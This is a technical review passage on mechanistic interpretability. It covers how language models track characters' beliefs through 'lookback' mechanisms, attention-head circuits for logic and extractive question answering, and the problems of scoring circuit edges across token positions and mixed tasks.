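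Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote their own set of stories, CausalToM. In a typical one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt begins with instructions that characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". So Bob believes the bottle contains beer and has no belief about the cup. Three of the four templates add sentences about who can see whom. If Bob can see what Carla does, he also believes the cup contains coffee.

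The researchers could swap in any of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents without making the story incoherent, because its events have no consequences. The stories are also too simple to test outdated beliefs like Anna's. Nobody changes a container after a character has seen it, so a character's belief is either correct or missing.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered 95% of the questions correctly without the visibility sentences and 92% with them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% and 9%. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories for which the model had answered the questions correctly.

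### How a lookback works

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers these questions with an operation they call a lookback. The model copies a label to two tokens. One copy, the address, sits at the earlier token alongside a piece of information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later token, where the model uses that information. Because the copies match, an attention head at the later token attends to the earlier token and copies the payload from it.

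The match works through the usual attention formula. The attention from position $t$ to an earlier position $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)^\top (W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weights that turn them into a query and a key, and $d_k$ is the length of those two vectors. A pointer in $r_t$ and a matching address in $r_s$ make the product large. RelP treats attention weights as constants, and so do attribution graphs (maps of which features fed which others on one prompt), so neither would give credit to the components that write the pointer.

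The labels in these stories are ordering IDs. They mark whether a character, a container or its contents came first or second, whatever the actual word. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. **Labelling.** Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a label for "first". Carla, the cup and the coffee get one for "second".
2. **Binding lookback.** At "coffee", the model stores the labels of Carla and the cup as an address, with the label "second drink" as the payload. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their labels to the end of the prompt as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and fetches "second drink".
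3. **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce such a roundabout method because the model processes "coffee" before the question appears. The model can store labelled facts and fetch one later instead of working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

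### Coffee, beer or tea

To test the answer lookback, the researchers patched the colon at the end of the prompt. In the original prompt, the answer about Carla's cup is "coffee". The counterfactual asks the same question, but Carla and her cup come first in the story and the drinks are new, so the answer is "tea". The team copied the residual stream at the colon from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time. The model's answer then depends on what the copied vector contains:

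| Content of the copied vector | Answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the answer yet | coffee |
| "The drink in Carla's cup" | coffee |
| "The first drink" | beer |
| The word itself | tea |

When the team patched layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they patched layers between 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which was wrong for both prompts. The model therefore seems to hold a reference to the first or second drink for about 20 layers, then replace it with the word itself between layers 52 and 56.

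With only two drinks in the story, a signal that just made the model less likely to choose the second drink would also produce "beer". That explanation is less likely because the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when the stories had three characters, containers and drinks.

The researchers tested the binding lookback in a similar way, by reversing the two sentences about the drinks, which keeps every word but changes the labels. When they replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with those for the same words in the reversed story, the model named the other drink, most reliably when they made the replacement in layers 33 to 38.

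They also swapped the labels at the characters and containers. This had little effect as long as the model could recompute the vectors at the drinks, because the address and pointer then changed together and still matched. When the researchers held those vectors fixed, swapping the labels in layers 20 to 34 flipped the answer. The hypothesis predicted both results, which is a harder test than a series of patches that all change the answer.

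For stories where one character can see the other, Prakash and colleagues propose a third step, the visibility lookback. They patched in values from a story where the character could see the action and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the visibility sentences changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In between, only patching both changed it, which is expected if one place holds the address and the other holds the pointer. The payload may be the ordering ID of the character being watched, but two characters are too few to tell.

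### From the template to other stories

The patching results were similar in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When the stories included a third character, none of the three models reliably answered the questions about visibility, so the team tested only the simpler stories, and only in Qwen.

BigToM's stories are more natural than CausalToM's templated ones, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct held the pointer and the answer in similar layers for both datasets. On BigToM, the pointer was in layers 33 to 51 and the answer appeared after layer 59. Prakash and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because BigToM's stories break when edited, which kept them from repeating every experiment. The directions that carried the pointer also differed significantly between the two datasets, so a circuit defined by them would not carry over from CausalToM to BigToM, even if the algorithm does.

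### Starting from a hypothesis

Prakash and colleagues wrote down an algorithm, worked out what it would output if one of its variables changed, and searched the model for a place where patching had the same effect. They did this instead of ranking the model's edges and keeping the top ones. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Unlike a faithfulness test, this method leaves the rest of the model working.

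They then narrowed each location to a subspace, a set of directions within the residual stream. From 500 stored activations they computed the main directions of variation, and they trained a mask on 80 examples to select the directions that produced the predicted answer. If $P$ projects a vector onto the selected directions, the patched vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I - P) h_o ,$$

where $h_c$ comes from the counterfactual run and $h_o$ from the original. Everything outside the selected directions stays as it was. The team also looked for attention heads whose weights line up with these directions, and found them mainly in the later layers, but did not ablate those heads.

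This approach suits stories because the researcher has to test only a few positions and already knows what each is supposed to do. An automatic search might have ranked components at "coffee" and at the colon highly without showing that one stores a label and the other looks it up. But the hypothesis-driven approach can confirm only an algorithm that somebody has thought of, so it helps little with passages for which nobody can write one down.

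A trained subspace can also pass the test without being part of the model's own mechanism. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, address this by testing subspaces on cases they were not trained on. Their prompts are a few short sentences that either state what colour Anna believes a cup is or imply it through what she saw. In the base models they tested, a subspace trained on one kind of prompt kept 74% to 97% of its effect on the other.

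Steele and colleagues also conclude that the lookback account applies only to inferred beliefs, which require a lookback to what the character saw, and that a stated belief reaches this subspace directly. Patching the subspace changed answers about reality as strongly as answers about belief, so the subspace seems to hold only the colour, while separate directions at the question determine whether the model reports the belief or the fact.

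A hypothesis can also fit a short template and fail on a longer one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested retrieval by order on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" with up to 20 groups of linked words. In Gemma 2 2B, the group's position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Two other mechanisms filled in. A lexical one looks for the group that contains the word in the question, and a reflexive one points directly at the answer word. The score for the answer in group $i$ is then approximately

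$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\} .$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms pick out, and the weights $w$ set how much each counts. The first term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ varies along the list. This mixture matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50).

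The positional account failed with 20 groups even when the prompt contained no other text. Adding filler sentences until the prompt was ten times as long changed the mixture of mechanisms little. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal nearly disappeared for most of the first half of the list. The lookback experiments used two or three groups, and order is still reliable with so few.

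### Beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied the outdated beliefs that CausalToM leaves out. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives out of sight, and then its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. A third version uses Python code, where `b = a.copy()` keeps the old value when the list `a` changes, but `b = a` does not. A state-only control has no belief or photograph and asks about the current state.

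Sahin and colleagues patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately, at the final token. One type of prompt pair changes only whether Alice's belief is out of date. In the first prompt, she misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the second, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head carries the signal "use the old location", patching it from the first prompt into the second should push the answer toward Juniper Lane. Like "beer" in the earlier experiment, Juniper Lane is the wrong answer to both prompts.

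Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Pairs that changed only the answer picked out later heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both things changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (r = 0.98 across all heads). Sahin and colleagues call the earlier group divergence heads and the later group retrieval heads, and found that both behave similarly across the tasks:

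| Tasks compared | Correlation, divergence | Correlation, retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Belief and state-only | Not applicable | 0.91 |

The state-only story involves only retrieval, since nothing in it could be out of date. Its high correlation suggests that the retrieval heads are not specific to belief.

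Steering gives more direct evidence that the divergence signal is shared. Sahin and colleagues steered 22 divergence heads by adding the average difference between their outputs on outdated and up-to-date prompts. On belief questions, the direction computed this way from the photograph task moved the answer by 23.2 logits more than a random direction did. The belief task's own direction moved it by 20.9 logits more than random, and the code direction by 15.6. Transfer was weaker elsewhere. On photograph questions, the code direction had only 23% of the effect of the photograph direction. Gemma-2-27B-it showed a similar division between earlier and later heads on the belief task, but they ran the steering experiments only in Qwen.

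The experiment doesn't show how the model works out that Alice missed the move. Patching at the final token finds the heads that deliver this information there, but not the computation over the story's sentences that produces it. That computation could include components specific to belief. The two versions of the belief story also differ in wording and sentence order, so patching between them works only because the final token plays the same role in both. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects the old or the current value and a lookback then fetches it, but they have not tested the two mechanisms together.

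### A circuit for simple rules

Logic puzzles require a model to combine several sentences without any story. Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, used problems of this form:

> Rules: K or L implies M. P implies Q. Facts: K is false. L is true. P is true. Question: what is the truth value of M?

In one of Hong and colleagues' logic problems, the model should begin its answer with "L", the fact that settles the question. If the question is changed to ask about Q, the answer should begin with "P", so changing one letter produces a good prompt pair. Existing logic benchmarks vary too much in wording for such controlled changes. Even with solved examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-9B got only about 83% of the "or" problems right and Mistral-7B about 70%. Both did worse with "and", so Hong and colleagues studied only "or" in these models. They also looked only at the first token of the answer,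 where the models' mistakes on these problems always began.

They found four families of attention heads. In Gemma-2-9B, the evidence for each was as follows, with attention measured on the current problem and not on the solved examples:

| Family | Heads | Attention of a typical head | Patching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | 4 | Over 85% on the conclusion of the relevant rule | Swapping the order of the rules and patching the heads' keys has the largest effect here |
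| Rule moving | 3 | About 50% on the letter in the question | Only the values (the content a head copies) matter, so the head reads the same place for either rule |
| Fact processing | 4 | About 60% on the correct fact | Swapping which facts are true has the largest effect here |
| Decision | 2 | About 80% on the correct letter | Changing the question affects where these heads attend |

Hong and colleagues then let only these heads work normally from the question letter onward, and gave all the other heads their values from the counterfactual prompt. The scores are the resulting logit difference divided by that of the full model:

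| Heads working normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

These are high scores for 13 heads in Gemma and 14 in Mistral, and every family is clearly needed. But the paired prompts are identical up to the question letter, so the test leaves the model's earlier processing of the rules and facts intact. It also places no restrictions on the MLP blocks. The circuit therefore explains how the model uses the rules and facts once it reaches the question, but not how it encodes them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call testing whether a reasoning circuit is sufficient "a major open problem".

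They also conclude that the models are lazy, meaning that most of the relevant work begins only after the question. The search partly guarantees this result, because changing the question can reveal only components that act after it. They found the same four families in the larger Gemma-2-27B, plus heads that respond to "and" and "or". Some of that model's fact-processing heads also bypassed the decision heads. They did not test longer chains of rules, so it is unknown whether the circuit would repeat the same steps or need new heads.

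### Answers copied from a passage

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, used generated passages instead of templates. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a passage for each of 1,000 factual questions, then changed the answer in the passage. One passage places Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, in Africa. A model that answers "Africa" must be using the passage rather than its memory. In a second version, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model had to rely on memory.

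For patching, they replaced the subject and the answer with unrelated words. They then copied each component's output at the last token from this corrupted run into the original run, restoring everything downstream to isolate the component's direct effect on the output. They added components in order of importance until the original answer had almost no probability.

In Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B, about ten heads were enough when the answer came from the passage, while more than 30 were needed when it came from memory. The list for Llama-3-8B hardly changed when the researchers used 200 questions instead of 1,000, or looked separately at questions about countries, capitals and languages. Removing these components' direct contributions cut the model's accuracy on another set of altered passages from 84% to 12%.

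In each model, one head attended sharply to the answer's location in the passage. Basu and colleagues used this head to identify the text an answer came from, and it outperformed several standard methods. In Llama-3-8B, its score fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step questions, of which there were few. When the models had to compare two things, the score was 0.14 if they could answer only "yes" or "no" and 0.48 if they could include supporting words from the passage. This is consistent with a head that mainly copies text, since "yes" is usually not in the passage.

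How the question directs this head to the right words remains unexplained. Basu and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for components that feed the first group, again only at the last token. They found some, but no clear use for them. In the Vinson Massif passage, the sentence with the answer refers to the mountain only as "it". A component that links this "it" to the mountain's name works at the passage's tokens, which the search did not cover.

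### Free wording and the last token

The four main studies differ in how far their prompts stray from a template and in where they patch:

| Study | Prompt | Wording | Positions searched | What they located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 34-word story after about 100 words of instructions | Four templates | Chosen words in the story and question, and the last token | Layers and directions |
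| Sahin and colleagues | Belief stories of about 75 to 80 words | Three story templates | The last token | Attention heads |
| Hong and colleagues | 27-word problem after four or six solved ones | One template | From the letter in the question onward | 13 or 14 attention heads |
| Basu and colleagues | Published examples of 17 to about 145 words | No template | The last token | About ten attention heads, plus an MLP block in Llama-3-8B |

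The researchers who traced information through the text needed fixed sentences, while those who varied the wording most patched only at the last token. This is a pattern across four studies, not a measured trade-off, but it has a simple explanation. The last token has the same role in every prompt, whereas the word that names Carla's drink has a counterpart in another story only if both stories come from the same template.

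How small a circuit seems also depends on where the researchers looked. Basu and colleagues found ten heads for a whole passage, while Wang and colleagues listed 26 for a single sentence about Mary and John. Only 13 of those 26 copy or suppress names at the end of the sentence, and those 13 are the closest counterparts to the ten heads.

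## Scoring components across many token positions

A search over a whole passage, rather than just its last token, has to combine each component's effects at many tokens. Researchers who find circuits by hand usually specify the position where each component acts. In the version of the indirect-object circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested, each of the 26 heads acts at one particular word. Yao and colleagues limited their agreement circuit to the subject and the final position, after checking that the relevant heads moved no information from either occurrence of "the".

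Most automatic methods give each edge a single score, summed over all tokens, and then keep or drop that edge at every position. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so a circuit found this way would keep the 26 heads of the indirect object identification circuit in 364 places instead of 26.

The practice is still common. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits this way for a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in a 21-token sequence, and they did not study differences between positions. Another of their tests shows how much position can matter. At the layer where patching worked best, they replaced the residual stream at 14 positions, one at a time. Only replacing it at the last position ever changed the copied word to the one from the other sequence.

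### Two errors from adding up the scores

Haklay and colleagues describe two errors that result from adding up scores over positions. One is cancellation, in which opposite effects at different tokens offset each other and an important edge gets a low score. The other is overestimation, in which many small effects add up to more than one large effect. Two invented edges show how this works:

| Edge | Score at each token | Total over 12 tokens | Total over 400 tokens |
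|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 at one token, −5 at another, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 at every token | 0.6 | 20 |

In the short prompt, A still ranks above B, although its effects of 6 and −5 mostly cancel, leaving a total of 1. In the long prompt, B ranks higher, with a total of 20. Ignoring the signs would raise A's total to 11, which fixes the cancellation but still leaves A behind B at 400 tokens. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any one token would put A first at both lengths, by 6 to 0.05.

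Longer prompts probably make both errors worse, because opposite effects have more chances to cancel and small effects have more places to add up. This is an inference, since Haklay and colleagues did not measure how the errors change with length. However, small effects might shrink as a prompt grows, because a head's attention weights sum to one and each token's share tends to fall when there are more tokens. B's total would then grow more slowly than in the table.

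Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small. For cancellation, they ranked the edges once by adding up absolute scores over all tokens and examples, and once by adding up signed scores within each example before taking absolute values. For overestimation, they compared the ranking by absolute scores with one that used only each edge's largest absolute score in each example. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data.

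| Top-ranked edges compared | Changed by cancellation | Control | Changed by overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges is about 325 edges, so each error changes roughly 55 of them, compared with about a dozen for the control. The effect is clear even in prompts this short. But determining which ranking produces the better circuit requires testing the circuits, not just comparing the rankings.

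### Scoring each position separately

To avoid both errors, Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching, which treats the same component at two tokens as two nodes. Most edges connect components at a single token, and the usual attribution formula can score these one token at a time. Attention heads also carry information between tokens, so the method adds edges from earlier tokens to later ones.

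The output of an attention head at token $t$ is

$$z_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t \to s}\, v_s .$$

Here $v_s$ is the value at token $s$ (the content that the head can copy from there), $\alpha_{t \to s}$ is the attention that $t$ pays to $s$, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. Because that attention depends on a query at $t$ and a key at $s$, each pair of tokens has three edges:

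- The **value edge** tests the content that the head copies from the earlier token.
- The **key edge** tests what makes the earlier token attract attention.
- The **query edge** tests what the head is looking for from the later token.

For each edge, the method swaps in the value, key or query from the counterfactual prompt and recomputes the head's output, $z^*_t$. It then estimates the effect on the logit difference $m$ as

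$$(z^*_t - z_t)^\top \, \nabla_{z_t} m .$$

Suppose a name mover at the final "to" puts 0.75 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.25 on "John". Full attention on "Mary" would add 2 to the logit difference, and full attention on "John" would subtract 2, so the head contributes 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. If the counterfactual key at "Mary" makes the two names match equally well, each gets 0.5 of the attention and the contribution falls to zero, so the key edge scores −1. If the attention stays the same but the counterfactual value at "Mary" adds nothing, the contribution falls to −0.5, so the value edge scores −1.5.

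RelP would miss this effect of the key, just as it would miss the pointers in the stories about beliefs.

To build a circuit from the scores, Haklay and colleagues start at the model's final output and work backwards. At each step, they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. They then remove any node with no path from the token embeddings.

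They first tried the method on the prompts about the years of a war, which all have the same length and structure. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the position-free ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from how they count edges. They count each edge in a position-free circuit 12 times, once per token, even if it matters at only one token. The extra edges do make the circuit less precise about where the computation happens, but its size can't be compared with sizes from studies that count each edge once.

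### How the number of edges grows

Scoring each position separately makes the graph much larger. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, each token can attend to itself and to every earlier token, which gives $T(T+1)/2$ pairs of positions for each head. Five tokens give 15 pairs and 300 tokens give 45,150, so a prompt 60 times as long has about 3,000 times as many pairs.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, with three edges for each pair of positions, plus its 32,491 ordinary edges at every token. The total is therefore about

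$$32{,}491\,T \;+\; 3 \times 144 \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2} .$$

| Tokens | Position pairs per head | Edges within tokens | Edges between tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 162,000 | 6,000 | 169,000 |
| 16 | 136 | 520,000 | 59,000 | 579,000 |
| 300 | 45,150 | 9.7 million | 19.5 million | 29.3 million |

This rough count agrees with the average of 593,474 edges that Haklay and colleagues report for indirect-object prompts, which would correspond to slightly more than 16 tokens. Beyond about 150 tokens, there are more edges between token positions than within them. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers counted 25.7 million edges for indirect-object prompts and about 33 million for the Winobias pronoun prompts. By the same calculation, a 300-token passage would have more than 600 million edges in that model.

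Even when attribution replaces exact patching, memory and computing time limit the search. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied a version of the method to models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Gemma-3-12B had about 1.46 million candidate edges even for prompts asking whether one sentence is grammatical. They name the quadratic growth with prompt length as the main constraint, and they used at most 500 prompt pairs for any task.

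When researchers rank millions of edges using a few hundred examples, some edges may also rank highly by chance. A longer prompt adds edges to the ranking without adding examples to check them against.

One way to reduce the number of position pairs is to train the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. In a version of Llama 3.2 1B that can read 8,192 tokens, about 0.4% of attention patterns remained active after this training. The model still found text hidden in a long context about as well as an ordinary version did. It scored 91.9% and 92.2% on two tests, and the ordinary version scored 91.8% and 92.5%.

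At full length, each head in that model has about 33.6 million position pairs. If 0.4% of them stayed active, about 134,000 would remain, which is still a large number. A circuit found in the sparse model also might not describe the original model. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead reduces the graph by averaging features over each turn of a conversation.

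### Combining prompts of different lengths

Researchers also have to combine scores from different examples, where corresponding words can be at different positions, just as they can within a pair. If one prompt begins "The war lasted" and another "The Black Plague lasted", averaging the scores at the third token would mix "lasted" with "Plague".

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that covers the whole prompt and applies to every example in a dataset. Their handmade schema divides the Mary-and-John prompt into "When", "Mary", "and", "John", "went", "to the store,", "John", "gave a drink" and "to". If another prompt has a longer phrase in place of "to the store,", the later spans keep their places in the list.

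The method first scores every edge between individual tokens. For each edge $e$ between two spans, it then adds up the scores of the matching token-level edges in each example and averages the totals over the dataset $D$:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e') .$$

Here $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in example $x$ that run between the two spans, and $g_x(e')$ is the score of one of them. The search then selects edges between spans. To test the circuit on an example, the method expands each selected edge back into all of its token-level edges. The schema therefore makes the final circuit simpler, but the method still has to score individual token-level edges.

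The formula still adds up signed scores within a span, so it doesn't fully remove the original errors either. If the two important tokens of invented edge A fall in the same span, its total is again 1. Long spans also contribute more terms. An edge between spans of 20 and 15 tokens adds up 300 scores, while an edge between two single tokens has one. This matters little for prompts of 12 to 21 tokens, but it could matter more in a story, where a whole sentence might be one span.

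### Generating the spans automatically

Writing a schema by hand requires some knowledge of how the model performs the task, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one instead. Claude proposed a schema for each of three groups of five examples, then merged the proposals into one. If it could not apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the 15 examples, the process started again. Claude then applied the finished schema to the whole dataset.

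In one version, the researchers also told Claude which tokens most influenced the studied model. They estimated each token's influence from its embedding and the gradient of the model's output. Claude then gave a token its own span if tokens in that role were influential in many examples.

An application of the schema counted as valid if the spans came in the right order and every token belonged to exactly one span. The researchers ran the process three times for each task and kept the best run. In the best runs, 92.4% to 100% of examples were valid, and Claude's choices matched a person's for 81.5% to 100% of the spans. But in one run on the indirect-object prompts, only 48.1% of examples were valid, even though the prompts came from just 15 templates.

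Haklay and colleagues then tested how often each circuit gave the same top answer as the full model. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits agreed with the model at much smaller sizes than position-free ones. Telling Claude which tokens were influential usually improved the circuits further and made them about as good as those from handmade schemas:

- **Later years.** Without the information about influence, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span. With it, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as the handmade schema did. The resulting circuits were more faithful at small sizes.
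- **Indirect objects.** Claude's schemas worked about as well as the handmade one in GPT-2 small and slightly better in Llama-3-8B. The handmade schema came from work on GPT-2 small, so it may not have suited the larger model. Repeated runs in Llama found little difference between schemas, however.
- **Winobias.** Although Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped wrong answer on all of these prompts, small circuits often gave the right one. As the researchers added more edges, the stereotyped answer took over.

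The Winobias result shows that a circuit can produce a sensible answer even when it is too small to reproduce the model's behaviour. The reversal was especially strong in the position-aware circuits. Haklay and colleagues suggest that these circuits include components that favour both answers, but they did not examine the components individually.

### When the order of the spans changes

A schema requires the spans to appear in the same order in every example, and even the indirect-object prompts did not meet this requirement. The name that the model should output comes first in some prompts ("Mary and John", when John is repeated) and second in others ("John and Mary"). Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as separate datasets with separate schemas. One span containing both names would have covered all the prompts but mixed the signals from the two names.

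Stories vary much more. Consider two invented versions of the same events:

> The bakery closes at noon. Rosa arrives at one. She walks home with her basket

> Rosa gets to the bakery at one. It closed at noon. She walks home with her basket

Both should continue with "empty", and both contain spans for the closing time, Rosa's arrival and her walk home. In the first version, "noon" comes before "one", so the model can compare the two times at "one". In the second, it can compare them at "noon". Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the edge that carries the closing time to the arrival exists only in the first version. The second version has an edge in the opposite direction, and a single graph with a fixed order cannot represent both.

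Each workaround has a drawback. Researchers could group the stories by the order of their facts, but three facts can appear in up to six orders and five facts in up to 120, although many of these would sound unnatural. Each group would need enough examples for its own search. Researchers could instead put both times in one span, but the comparison would then happen inside that span, where its scores would be mixed with others and might cancel out.

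Paraphrases can differ in more than order. One may mention the closing time twice, and another may leave it out and say that the lights were off. Haklay and colleagues allow an empty span as a last resort, but their schema has no place for an unexpected extra span.

They leave relaxing the fixed order to future work. Rai and colleagues also put the two name orders into separate datasets when they vary the wording of indirect-object prompts. Sorting prompts by name order is easier than grouping them by the mechanism the model uses, because the researcher can see the order in the text.

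Some recent studies choose models and prompts that avoid the problem. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for components that affect choices between sooner and later rewards. They chose a Qwen3 model partly because it answers without writing out its reasoning first. Such reasoning would have shifted the token positions they needed to align for patching.

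Feldhus and colleagues went further and used no schema. They asked five models to rate text from 1 to 5, for example on how positive a review is or how logically consistent a hypothesis is with a premise. They numbered the tokens from the end of the prompt, so the final "Rating:" always has the same position, however long the text is.

Counting token positions from the end of the prompt allows different pairs to have different lengths, but the two prompts within a pair must still have the same number of tokens. Only the closing question aligns reliably, because it is the same for every example in a task. The fortieth token from the end may belong to the premise in one example and the hypothesis in another. Even within a pair, the two prompts contain different texts with opposite ratings, so tokens at the same position may have nothing in common.

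In half of the pairs used by Feldhus and colleagues, the first text deserves the higher rating, and in the other half it deserves the lower one. An edge that favours high ratings would therefore get scores of opposite sign in the two halves, and these could average to zero. They prevent this by reversing the sign of the score when the first text has the lower rating. This correction stops scores from cancelling across pairs, but they can still cancel across tokens unless each position is scored separately.

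In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between the paired prompts. Random edges recovered almost none. In the other four combinations, recovery stayed near zero for Gemma-3-12B on reviews and on rating responses to users, and was partial or slower for Llama-3.1-8B on reviews and on premises and hypotheses.

In Gemma-3-27B, restoring five edges was enough to recover the whole difference in ratings of responses to users. As in the study of discourse relations, the restored values come from the full model's run, so this high score doesn't show that the edges can work out the ratings on their own. They may only pass on a rating that the model has already computed.

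Feldhus and colleagues' formulas also include only value edges between tokens, with the attention weights held fixed. These edges can show what a head copies from the premise to the hypothesis, but not why it attended to that part of the premise.

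## When one task is solved in several ways

Researchers combine scores over examples as well as over tokens. Averaging the scores reduces noise if the model solves every prompt in the same way, but if it uses one method on some prompts and another on the rest, the average may not describe either method.

The bakery story shows how easily this could happen. A model can work out that Rosa's basket is empty by comparing the closing time with her arrival, or it can rely on the locked door. Suppose it does the first in some stories and the second in others. These invented scores show what averaging would do to four edges:

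| Edge | Score when the model compares times | Score when it relies on the door | Average, half of each | Average, 90% times and 10% door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the times | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Uses the door | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Helps with both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Helps one, hurts the other | 4 | −4 | 0 | 3.2 |

With a cutoff of 1, the evenly mixed dataset gives a circuit made up of the first three edges. This circuit combines parts of both methods but leaves out the fourth edge, which has a large effect on every prompt. The 90/10 dataset gives a circuit without the edge for the door, so it misses how the model handles the other 10% of stories.

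A faithfulness test may not reveal the mixture. When the model solves a story by comparing times, the edges for the door carry the same values as in the intact model, so keeping them does little harm. But the extra edges make the circuit harder to interpret, because no single prompt depends on the whole circuit.

### Mixing two tasks on purpose

To see whether this happens in practice, Rai and colleagues combined prompts from tasks that a model solves differently. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). Another was entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with the top 5% of the model's edges:

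| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's specialised circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as the specialised ones. Of its edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, not a new method that works for both tasks.

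The mixed circuit is no larger than the others because the researchers fixed the size of every circuit at 5% of edges. It contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges and still matches that circuit's score, so addition needed less than 5%. The smallest circuit that reaches a target score would probably have more edges for the mixture than for addition alone.

### Variants of a single task

Prompts for the same task can differ in wording, complexity or kind of content. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks that differed in these ways. Some indirect-object prompts had three people instead of two, and others used letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task, in up to three models.

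They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain, so even a small drop counted if it was reliable.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
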